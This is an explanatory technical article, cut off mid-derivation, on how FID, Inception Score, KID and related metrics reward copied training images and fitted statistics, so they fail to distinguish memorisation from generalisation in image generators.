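# Why FID, Inception Score and CLIPScore Cannot Tell Memorisation from Generalisation in Image Generators

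## What it means for an image generator to generalise

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, is a neural network that produces images after training on a large collection of existing ones. Researchers rank generators mostly by automatic scores. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. Others are the Inception Score, precision and recall, and, for generators that take a written prompt, CLIPScore. A generator that only reproduces its training images can do as well on these scores as one that has learned to make new images, and it often does better.

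An image generator is trained to learn the true distribution, the unknown source that makes some pictures common and others rare. The training images are a finite sample from that distribution, and reproducing them is not the goal. For dog photographs, the true distribution covers every photograph that someone might take, while a training set holds perhaps a few thousand. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as learning, from such a sample, a procedure whose new samples follow approximately the same distribution. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes novelty in its definition, under which a model generalises if it learns the underlying distribution from finite data and produces novel samples.

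Most research on copying concerns two designs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, in which one network turns random numbers into an image while a second estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The two networks train against each other. To train a diffusion model, the program adds random noise to a training image and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over 1,000 steps in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

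### Noise and copies

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use the word generalisation only for a model that achieves both novelty and fidelity. They separate the two properties using a pair of useless generators. One outputs random pixels, so its images are new but don't depict anything. The other outputs its own training images, which are realistic but not new.

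Marion and Wu count accuracy about the whole distribution as part of fidelity. It is clearer to treat the two separately, as Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) do in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. Fidelity is then how real the images look, diversity is how much of the true variety they cover, and novelty is whether they differ from the training images. A generator that repeatedly makes one flawless cat has fidelity but not diversity. Human judges might not notice, because a model can earn a good mark from them with a single good output, as Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*.

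Generalisation means producing new images that follow the true distribution. Memorisation means producing training images or near-copies of them, which some papers call data-copying. A model can fail to generalise without memorising, as the noise generator does. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified class of diffusion models. The training error can vanish without the model reproducing its training images, but at nearly the same point the model stops approximating the true distribution.

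No definition of memorisation is universally accepted, as Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. They count an image as replicated content if any object in it, foreground or background, appears identically in a training image, apart from minor changes. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, are stricter. They measure the pixel distance between whole images on a scale from 0 to 1 and require it to fall below a threshold. Stable Diffusion's portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz counts as memorised because it lies 0.031 from a training photograph. Its picture of Barack Obama is entirely recognisable but does not count, because even the nearest training images are more than 0.3 away.

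Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, use "memorisation" much more broadly, for any systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, even if it never outputs a copy. The narrow sense, reproducing training images, is enough for judging scores, because a score that misses outright copies is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

### The copying baseline

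Now imagine a model whose output is a random draw from its own training set. This is the copying baseline. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, proposed it as the minimum that a useful generator should beat. In symbols, a model q outperforms memorisation if

D(p, q) < D(p, p_train)

where p is the true distribution, p_train is the training set treated as a distribution, and D is whatever measure of distance the score uses.

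The training set is a fair sample from the true distribution. To someone who has never seen the set, a photograph picked from it at random is exactly as likely to show a wet spaniel on a beach as a newly taken one. Its fidelity is perfect, and a batch of such photographs has the diversity of real photographs, up to the size of the training set.

The copying baseline can be detected only by comparing its outputs with the training set, image by image, or by finding repeats among them, and small batches often contain no repeats. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. About six in ten batches of 224 random draws from it contain no repeats, and a batch without repeats is statistically equivalent to a batch of fresh photographs. Gulrajani and colleagues extend this to a general limit. If m generated images are enough to estimate a distance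 reliably, that distance can barely separate a good model from a memorised list of m² of the model's outputs.

### Held-out data and likelihood

The standard way to check for memorisation in machine learning is to test the model on a held-out set (or test set) of real images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. This works very well for a classifier, a network that assigns labels to images, because each held-out image has a known label that the network could not have stored. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks learned every training label, but their error on the held-out images was 90%, which is what guessing gives with ten classes.

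No held-out image is the correct answer for a generated image, so we can only test whether the generated batch as a whole resembles the held-out batch. A baseline that copies its training images passes this test, because the training and held-out images come from the same source.

The closest equivalent to held-out accuracy is likelihood, which is how much probability the model assigns to held-out images. In principle, it exposes copying. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) considers a model that places a very narrow bell curve on each training image. Its samples look excellent because they are training images with imperceptible noise. But it assigns almost no probability to anything else, so its likelihood on held-out images is very poor.

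Yet the field does not rank image generators by likelihood, partly because it cannot be computed exactly for many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues list the lack of an explicit representation of the model's probabilities among the disadvantages of GANs. They instead estimated the likelihood with a Parzen window, which places a bell curve on each generated sample and computes the likelihood from those curves. Theis and colleagues showed that this estimate can favour a crude model over the true distribution. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243, while samples from a crude clustering model scored 313, where higher is better. For diffusion models, Ho and colleagues could report only a bound on the likelihood. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) therefore concludes that any method for assessing such models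 must rely on their samples alone.

The other reason is that likelihood says little about what the images look like. Theis and colleagues give a short argument for this. Let p be an excellent model and q a generator of white noise, and build a mixture that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%:

log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

Almost all samples from the mixture are noise, yet its log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). By comparison, the log-likelihoods of different models on images of CIFAR-10's size can differ by thousands of nats.

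The same argument works with copies in place of noise, and this version is more relevant here. If q is the copying baseline, the mixture outputs training images 99% of the time, yet its held-out log-likelihood is still within 4.61 nats of the excellent model's. So held-out likelihood identifies a generator that only copies, but not one that copies 99% of the time.

Held-out likelihood and FID can also disagree on real models. Ho and colleagues list an older generator, Gated PixelCNN, at 3.03 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images, against at most 3.75 for their own diffusion model (lower means better likelihood). The older model's FID is 65.93 and theirs is 3.17, where lower is also better. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID.

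Another held-out measure for diffusion models is the error they make when removing noise from unseen images. Marion and Wu find that this error can detect memorisation but tracks visual quality poorly. Its detection is also incomplete, since Garnier-Brun and colleagues identify a phase of training in which the error is still falling even though the generated images are already unusually close to training images.

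### Feature networks and reference sets

The remaining scores are computed from samples, and most follow a two-step recipe set out by Stein and colleagues. First, a feature network, which is a neural network already trained for another purpose, turns every image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Second, a formula compares the vectors from the generated images with those from real ones. FID compares the centres and spreads of the two sets of vectors, while precision and recall count how many vectors in one set fall near vectors in the other. The Inception Score and CLIPScore also rely on a trained network but don't need a set of real images. The Inception Score uses the labels that a classifier assigns, and CLIPScore compares an image with a text.

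The usual feature network is Inception-v3, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. FID uses 2,048 numbers from a late layer of this network rather than its predicted class. Common alternatives are CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images without labels.

Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, because scores built on Inception-v3 do not match people's judgements of which images look real. A better network does not solve the separate problem of copying. An exact copy has the same feature vector as its original in any network, so its features are always those of a real image.

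The real images in the comparison form the reference set, which may be the training set or a held-out set. Ho and colleagues computed their FID of 3.17 against the training set, "as is standard practice", and got 5.24 against the test set. The difference doesn't prove copying, since CIFAR-10's test set is only a fifth the size of its training set and FID tends to worsen with fewer images. But using the training set as the reference means comparing the copying baseline with the images it copied. A held-out set avoids this, though the copying baseline can still score well because the training images are a fair sample of the same source.

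### Finding a copy

The direct way to catch copying is to find the training image nearest to each generated image. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, printing the nearest training examples beside samples from their GAN as evidence against memorisation. They and others long measured nearness by pixel distance, which is fragile. Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by a few pixels, which is barely visible, and in one example a two-pixel shift made a different training image the nearest. A model that stored slightly shifted training images would easily pass such a check.

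*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a feature network designed to detect copied images. Meta AI developed it for content moderation, to recognise altered copies of uploaded images. The paper counts two images as copies if both come from the same original picture. During training, each image is altered in two ways, by cropping, blurring, recolouring or adding text, and the network learns to give both versions nearly the same vector. An extra term in the training objective pushes the vectors of different images apart. Two photographs of different spaniels should therefore have vectors that are far apart, whereas a network trained to classify should place them close together. SSCD represents each image as a vector of 512 numbers and measures the similarity of two images by the cosine of the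 angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical images.

This specialisation makes SSCD better at finding copied content. Somepalli and colleagues tested ten feature networks on images into which they had pasted an altered object or background from another picture. On one such set, SSCD found the source with an average precision of 67 out of 100, compared with 20 for CLIP. They then generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion, using captions from its training data. Of these, 1.88% had a similarity above 0.5 to some training image, a threshold above which they saw a significant amount of copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) puts the share at about 1.2% for prompts written by real users. Both figures are probably too low. Somepalli and colleagues, for instance, searched only 12 million of the more than two billion training images.

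The threshold is a convention, and Marion and Wu set theirs at 0.6. A threshold can sensibly be checked by measuring how similar the training images are to each other. Somepalli and colleagues did this for models of celebrity faces. With 300 training images, most of the generated faces were far closer to a training image than the training images were to one another, but with the full collection the two sets of similarities largely overlapped.

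SSCD also produces false matches and misses some copies. Pizzi and colleagues warn that it may flag different photographs of the same landmark as copies, and that it has trouble when the copied part fills only a small region of a collage. Simple textures also produce false matches. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image collection, reports false matches between images built on a shared template, found when using SSCD to remove more than five million near-duplicates.

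## Inception Score and FID: what the two formulas measure

The Inception Score, the older of the two, began as a substitute for human judges. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) first paid online workers to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the task setup and the workers' motivation, and changed drastically once the workers got feedback on their mistakes. The automatic score the researchers proposed instead needs only the generated images and a classifier, and it agreed well with human judgement.

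### The Inception Score

The classifier is Inception-v3. Given an image x, it outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels y, written p(y|x). The average of these probabilities over the whole generated batch is p(y), the overall share of each label. The score is

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where E is the average over the generated images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

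KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) = Σ p(y|x) log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over the labels and is zero when the two sets are identical. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite the formula in a way that makes its two aims visible:

log IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

H is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and log 1,000, its maximum, when all 1,000 labels are equally likely. H(y) is the entropy of the label shares in the whole batch, so a high value means the batch covers many labels. H(y|x) is the entropy of the label probabilities for a single image, averaged over the batch, so a low value means the classifier usually gives one label most of the probability. The score therefore lies between 1 and 1,000, and higher is better.

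Suppose a generator makes k images, each showing a different label so clearly that the classifier is certain. For each image, p(y|x) is 1 for its own label and 0 for the rest, while p(y) is 1/k for each of the k labels. The divergence is then log(1 ÷ (1/k)) = log k for every image, and the score is exp(log k) = k. Ten clear images of ten different things therefore score 10, while one clear image repeated any number of times scores 1. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that m images cannot score more than m, and that m clear images of m different labels reach this limit.

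Real photographs score far below the maximum. Barratt and Sharma measured the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which cover all 1,000 classes, and got between 63 and 66 depending on the version of the network. A generator that had stored 100 photographs, each with a different label and classified with certainty, would score 100. Repeating each photograph 500 times to fill a batch of 50,000 would not change the score, because equal repetition leaves both averages unchanged. Barratt and Sharma point out that a model that memorised a suitable subset of its training data would score extremely well. They ask researchers who report the score to also provide separate evidence that their model is not reproducing training images.

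The Inception Score formula uses no real images. Heusel and colleagues call this its main drawback, because the true distribution need not get the best score. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with data that are single numbers from two overlapping classes, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. Numbers near zero could belong to either class, so the classifier is unsure about them. A generator scores higher if it avoids them and produces only enormous positive and negative numbers, which do not occur in the real data.

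In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) trained eight GANs on photographs of bedrooms. All eight had a higher Inception Score than real bedrooms from the test set, which scored 2.36, even though one model had a very poor FID of 292.77. Bedrooms are an unfair case because the ImageNet labels do not divide them into kinds, but the labels also fit CIFAR-10 poorly, the dataset for which Salimans and colleagues proposed the score. Barratt and Sharma report that the average entropy of the classifier's output is 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10 training images and 6.51 bits for random pixels, which puts CIFAR-10 closer to noise than to ImageNet. Switching between two implementations of the network with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet changed the score of the CIFAR-10 images by 11.5%.

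Barratt and Sharma also built a generator that optimises the Inception Score directly. It starts each image from random pixels and changes them slightly, up to 100 times, to raise the classifier's probability for a target label. It cycles through the 1,000 labels, using one per image. The images still look like noise, but they have an Inception Score of 986.10 because the classifier is nearly certain about each one and the labels are evenly spread. When Barratt and Sharma started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the images looked no better or worse than the GAN's originals but scored about 900. The best published scores on CIFAR-10 at the time were around 10.

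Ordinary training would not produce such images, because they exploit weaknesses of one particular network, but they show how little a high score guarantees. Barratt and Sharma add that the copying baseline is a special case of their method, in which one starts from a random training image and leaves it unchanged.

### FID

Heusel and colleagues designed FID to compare generated images with real ones. They started from the fact that two distributions are the same if the averages of enough functions, such as x, x² and x³, agree under both. These averages are called moments. Heusel and colleagues applied this to Inception-v3's 2,048 features, because it is hard to tell from raw pixel values what an image shows. "For practical reasons", they kept only the first two moments, which are the mean of each feature and the covariance. The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how each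 pair of features varies together.

The mean and covariance leave the shape of the distribution open. Heusel and colleagues assumed a Gaussian, or normal, distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to many dimensions, because it adds the least further structure to a given mean and covariance. FID is the squared Fréchet distance between the Gaussian fitted to the real features and the one fitted to the generated features:

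FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

Here μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the real features, and μg and Σg are the mean and covariance of the generated features. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the covariances, using the trace, Tr, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each Gaussian is a heap of sand, the squared Fréchet distance between them is the average squared distance a grain travels when someone reshapes one heap into the other as efficiently as possible.

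With a single feature, the formula is much simpler. The covariances are then ordinary variances, σr² and σg², and

FID = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the real data follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that produces the same distribution shifted by 0.1 has an FID of 0.1² = 0.01. A second generator produces only two values, −1 and +1, equally often. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its FID is exactly 0, a perfect score. It therefore scores better than the first generator, which has the right shape and only a small error in its mean.

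Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging celebrity photographs in six ways, including blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated or moved in the wrong direction. Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the Inception Score steadier than Heusel and colleagues had reported. Both sets of tests cover only damage that shifts the mean or the covariance.

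### How few points are enough

The two-point trick works in any number of dimensions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares a standard normal distribution in d dimensions with a uniform distribution over a cube that runs from −√3 to √3 along every axis. The normal distribution has tails and the uniform one has sharp edges, but they have the same mean and covariance, so their Fréchet distance is 0. Changing the feature network to DINOv2 would not help, because the formula would still use only the mean and covariance.

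Instead of a continuous cube, the trick can use just d + 1 points, which are enough to match any mean and covariance in d dimensions exactly. The construction starts with a (d + 1) × (d + 1) table of numbers whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, with the same number throughout the first column. Deleting the first column and multiplying the remaining entries by √(d + 1) leaves d + 1 rows, each of which is a point in d-dimensional space.

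These points have a mean of zero, because every remaining column was at right angles to a constant column and therefore adds up to zero. Their covariance is the identity matrix, meaning that each coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated, because the columns were at right angles to each other. Call the points v₀, v₁, …, v_d. To match a given mean μ and covariance Σ, move them to

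xᵢ = μ + Σ^½ vᵢ

The new points have mean μ and covariance Σ. In one dimension the construction gives back −1 and +1, and in two dimensions it gives the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the real features vary in every direction, matching Σ takes at least d + 1 points, because any d points lie in a flat slice of the space and have no variance perpendicular to it.

Inception-v3 has 2,048 features, so 2,049 feature vectors are enough for an FID of exactly 0 against any collection of real images, however large. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu et al., 2026) proves a similar result with a different set of up to 4,096 vectors. It places two vectors on each axis of variation of the real features, at equal distances on either side of the mean, and gives more weight to the axes along which the features vary more.

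FID compares means and covariances that come to about 2.1 million numbers, but these are all averages over the batch, so they constrain individual images very weakly.

This argument has an important gap, because the vectors need not correspond to any image. Bińkowski and colleagues note that Inception-v3 cannot output a negative feature, but the construction allows negative coordinates. Even a vector without negative entries may not come from any image. The argument therefore proves that the formula cannot tell very different sets of vectors apart, but leaves open whether anyone could exploit this with actual images.

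### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) starts with 512 images of noise, each 64 pixels square, and a reference set of real ImageNet photographs. A program passes the noise images through Inception-v3 and compares the mean and covariance of their features with those of the reference set. It then slightly adjusts the pixels of all 512 images to reduce the gap, keeping the network fixed, and repeats the process.

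The finished images are still visual noise with no recognisable objects, yet their FID is 24.7. Chen also scored 512 real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference set, and they got 58.6. Lower is better, so by FID the noise is more realistic than the photographs. The ranking was the same with CIFAR-10, where the noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

But the comparison is not quite fair, for two connected reasons. First, two sets of photographs from the same source should be at distance 0, and the score of 58.6 comes from measuring 2,048 features with only 512 images. Second, Chen fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them, so they could match accidental peculiarities of those photographs that the held-out photographs had no chance to match. Copies of the reference photographs would have scored exactly 0.

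Without this advantage, noise images that matched the reference perfectly would tie with real photographs instead of beating them. FID depends only on means and covariances, so these images would be interchangeable with the reference photographs in any other FID comparison. Against a new reference set, they would score what those photographs score, which is about 58.6. Chen's match was imperfect, so the actual images might do somewhat worse.

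A second experiment by Chen supports this reasoning, though it used feature vectors instead of images. Chen drew the vectors from an artificial two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the features of real CIFAR-10 images, but did not fit any sample to the particular reference set. With 2,000 vectors in each batch, the artificial vectors had an FID of 24.5 and the real ones 24.3. With 25,000, the FIDs were 2.00 and 1.99.

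### Why real images score so badly in small batches

Chen's figures also show that FID depends strongly on the number of images. Comparing real CIFAR-10 images with other real CIFAR-10 images, where the true distance is 0, gave an FID of 121.0 with 200 images in each batch, 24.3 with 2,000 and 1.99 with 25,000.

This is a bias, not just random error. FID can never be negative, so when the true value is 0, errors in the estimate can only push it upwards and cannot cancel out. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a perfect generator draws N numbers from a standard normal distribution. The squared error in their mean is 1/N on average, and the squared error in their standard deviation averages about 1/(2N), so the expected FID is about 1.5/N. With 2,048 features, such errors accumulate over every feature and every pair of features.

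Berthet and colleagues describe a further problem with batches smaller than the number of features. A batch of 512 vectors can vary in at most 511 directions, so the estimated covariance is zero in at least 1,537 of the 2,048 directions. A second batch of 512 real photographs varies in a different set of directions, and the formula counts the mismatch as a real difference, which explains most of Chen's 58.6.

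Researchers usually score 50,000 generated images, as Heusel and colleagues did, which makes the bias much smaller. Using the same number for every model would seem to take care of the rest. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that it does not. For a batch of N images, the expected score is approximately

FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N

where FID_∞ is the score with unlimited images. The constant K depends on the generator, so two models measured with the same N have different amounts of bias. In one of their experiments, two GANs with the same design, trained separately, changed places depending on N. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an artificial case with 2,048 dimensions in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order.

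To correct the bias in FID, Chong and Forsyth compute it for several batch sizes N, plot the scores against 1/N and extend the straight line to where 1/N is zero. Small batches make FID too high and the Inception Score too low, so both are too pessimistic. The extrapolation corrects both, but it does not help detect copying because it only gives a better estimate of the same two formulas.

Even with large batches, many recent generators now get better FID scores than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. They also trained a generator to minimise FID itself, and it reached 0.72. People can still easily tell generated images from real ones.

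Yang and colleagues mainly blame the ageing Inception features, and their results don't isolate the effect of reducing those features to a mean and covariance. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this kind of over-optimisation "Fréchet hacking" and also tries to fix it by changing the features, adding a network that keeps changing as the generator trains.

The score of 0.72 is also no evidence of copying, because this last stage of training gave the generator only the mean and covariance of the real features, and no real images. A model can therefore get a better FID than real photographs by fitting the statistics that FID measures. A suspiciously good FID is hard to interpret because either copying or this kind of fitting can produce it.

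### KID

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to avoid two weaknesses of FID, its bias and its assumption of a Gaussian. The assumption is plainly false for Inception features, which are never negative and of which about 2% are typically exactly zero. KID uses the same features but compares them in pairs. The similarity of two feature vectors x and y is

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

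where x·y is the sum of the products of their entries and d is the number of features. KID combines three averages of this similarity:

KID = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r)

The first average is over pairs of different generated images, the second over pairs of different real images, and the third over pairs with one of each. If generated and real images come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal apart from random error, and KID is 0. The estimate is unbiased, so in that case it falls below 0 about as often as above it. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test images, KID was essentially 0 with 2,000 images, whereas FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

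With a single feature, the cube is easy to multiply out, and the formula becomes

KID = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²

where Δm₁, Δm₂ and Δm₃ are the differences between the real and generated averages of x, x² and x³. KID thus adds a third moment to the two that FID uses. The third moment reflects skewness, which is how lopsided a distribution is. Take a generator that outputs 2 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so its FID against a standard normal is 0. But its average cube is 1.5 instead of 0, and its KID is 1.5² = 2.25.

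The generator that outputs only −1 and +1 is symmetric, like the normal distribution, so the average of x³ is 0 for both, and the generator's KID is also 0. The two distributions first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 1 for the generator and 3 for the normal distribution, but KID does not include that average. Chen states the general rule that KID is 0 whenever all moments up to the third agree.

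Chen's noise images had a KID of −0.000052, against 0.0000086 for the held-out photographs. The noise again had the nominally better score, but both values are practically 0, so KID showed no difference between the noise and the reference photographs. Chen had optimised the images only for FID, so matching the first two moments was in practice enough to get a near-zero score on a metric that also uses the third. As with FID, the noise had an advantage over the held-out photographs because it was fitted to the reference.

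KID is unbiased when the generated images are independent of the reference set, but copies of the reference are not independent of it. If the generated batch is identical to the reference set, the third average includes each image paired with itself, while the first two leave such pairs out. An image is more similar to itself than to others, so the third average is the largest and KID is below 0. An exact copy of the reference therefore scores slightly better than a perfect model does on average.

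### Two separate defects

The noise images and the stored photographs score well because of different defects in the formulas. The noise images score well because the formulas summarise a distribution too crudely. The Inception Score reduces it to label probabilities, FID to a mean and covariance, and KID to three moments. The stored photographs score well because no term in any of these formulas depends on whether an image was in the training set.

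Researchers can repair the first defect with a better summary, such as Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND). To compute it, they pick a random direction in the feature space and record how far along that direction each real and each generated vector lies. They sort both lists, pair the values in order from smallest to largest, and average the squared differences. They repeat this for many directions and average the results. With unlimited images and directions, MIND is 0 only if the real and generated features have identical distributions. In Berthet and colleagues' tests, MIND also needed only 5,000 images, whereas FID needs 50,000.

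The single-feature examples show what the repair achieves. The real data again follow a standard normal distribution, and the values are for unlimited samples. The MIND values omit the constant that would bring them to FID's scale. Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Generator's output | FID | KID | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right bell curve, shifted by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
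| −1 and +1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 a fifth of the time, otherwise −0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
| An exact copy of the real data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MIND gives both two-valued generators a clearly worse score than the slightly shifted bell curve, as it should. But the exact copy still gets a perfect score, because the distance between a set and its copy has to be 0. Any score that takes only generated images and a reference set, and that improves as the two become more alike, will also give an exact copy a perfect score.

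Heusel and colleagues used the training set as the reference, as most researchers still do, so a generator that output every training image exactly once would have an FID of 0. Using several feature networks does not change this. Yang and colleagues propose a score that divides the Fréchet distance in each of six networks by the distance for real validation photographs, then averages the results, and the same generator would still score 0. Validation photographs score 1 by definition and Yang and colleagues' best generator scores 1.89, so the new score no longer rates generated images above real ones.

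Copying was built into the original test of FID. For their experiments with damaged photographs, Heusel and colleagues computed the reference statistics from the whole collection of celebrity faces, then scored 50,000 faces picked at random from the same collection. The undamaged faces were exact copies of reference images, and they had the best score. That was correct for this test, which was meant to check that FID gets worse as images get worse, but it also makes copying the ideal result.

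With a held-out reference set, FID penalises copying only indirectly, when the generator repeats images. A generator that had memorised only 200 photographs would have to repeat them many times to fill a batch of 50,000, and its estimated mean and covariance would be as poor as those from 200 new photographs. This penalty is for lack of diversity, and it shrinks as the training set grows. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it is so small that the copying baseline gets a better FID than a trained model.

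FID can also favour copying when the reference images are held out. Jones, Noutahi and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy*, trained a generator on microscope images of cells treated with various drugs or genetic changes. They stress that FID values are comparable only for the same number of images and the same reference set, so they gave their results a scale by scoring real training images against held-out images with the same mixture of treatments. The training images had an FID of 3.73, 8.11 and 2.30 on three collections, and a KID close to 0 on each.

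Jones and colleagues use these values to approximate a perfect generator's score, and their model comes within one FID point of them on all three collections. The comparison sensibly accounts for FID's bias. But a program that returned a random training image of the requested treatment would get the same scores as the real images, because its output would be those images.

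## The CIFAR-10 copying test: memorised images outscore a trained model

In an ICLR 2019 paper, Gulrajani and colleagues tested the copying baseline on CIFAR-10. They trained a WGAN-GP, a popular GAN variant, and scored its images, then scored the training images as if a model had produced them.

| Score | GAN | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against the training set (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
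| FID against the held-out set (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |

The training images score better than the trained model in every comparison. Their FID against the training set is 0.51 rather than 0, presumably because 50,000 random draws from 50,000 images miss about 37% of them and repeat many of the others.

The copies score an FID of 5.63 against held-out images. Sample size probably accounts for most of that, since Bińkowski and colleagues got about 8.1 for the same comparison with 10,000 images from each set. The copies score worse against held-out images than against the training set, while the GAN's score stays the same. But researchers usually rank models by a single FID, and the copies score far better than the GAN against either set.

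This GAN was weak by later standards. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues scored 5.24 against the held-out images, nominally better than the copies' 5.63, though the two figures may come from different code and different numbers of images. A strong model can therefore roughly tie with the copies, but making new images cannot put it far ahead, because 5.63 is already close to what new photographs from the same source would score. A model could get far ahead only by fitting FID's own statistics.

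Gulrajani and colleagues argue that the copying test is relevant even though few researchers would knowingly present a list of training images as a new model. Researchers develop models with the benchmark score in mind, and if a trivial method can win, a better score is weak evidence of progress on the hard part of the problem. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) criticises most studies for treating memorisation as an extreme or hypothetical problem, and Stein and colleagues later found exact copies among the outputs of most CIFAR-10 generators they tested.

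### How few copies are enough

Gulrajani and colleagues then asked how many images a model would have to memorise to beat a GAN. They trained another WGAN-GP on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They picked n training photographs at random, scored a model that outputs only those, and looked for the smallest n at which its average score beat the GAN's.

Memorising 32 photographs was enough to outscore the trained model on Inception Score, and 1,024 were enough on FID. Both numbers are powers of two, which suggests that the researchers tried only such sizes, so the exact thresholds may be somewhat lower.

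The Inception Score of 32 images cannot exceed 32, but that limit is evidently high enough to beat the GAN. FID penalises the lack of variety, but too weakly. The features of 1,024 photographs have no variance in half of the 2,048 directions in Inception-v3's feature space, yet this set, about 2% of the training data, got a better FID than the GAN.

The GAN was probably far more diverse. Gulrajani and colleagues expected it to produce at least about 100,000 recognisably different images, based on *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017). That paper uses the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. More generally, repeats become likely once a batch reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities.

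Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye. With a standard GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the GAN could produce at most about 400², or 160,000, different faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so this GAN lacked diversity even though it had not memorised its training data.

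On CIFAR-10 they tested a stronger GAN, one class at a time. It produced duplicate cars in batches of 50, which suggests it can generate about 2,500 different cars, while the training set has 5,000. A copying baseline can therefore be both more realistic and more diverse than a trained GAN, so some of its lead on the usual scores is deserved. These counts are rough, and Bińkowski and colleagues caution that people judge duplicates too subjectively for reliable comparisons between models.

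### Why a small sample cannot expose a list

Gulrajani and colleagues' general argument about scores also relies on birthday arithmetic and adapts a construction by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012). They generate m² images from any model q and store them in a list. A second model, q_list, outputs random draws from this list, so it can never produce anything new. They also assume that m generated images are always enough to estimate the score D to within ε.

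Now draw m images from the list. They form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the two images in a pair are the same stored image with probability 1/m². The expected number of repeated pairs is therefore

m(m − 1)/2 × 1/m² = (m − 1)/(2m) ≈ ½

The probability of no repeats at all is

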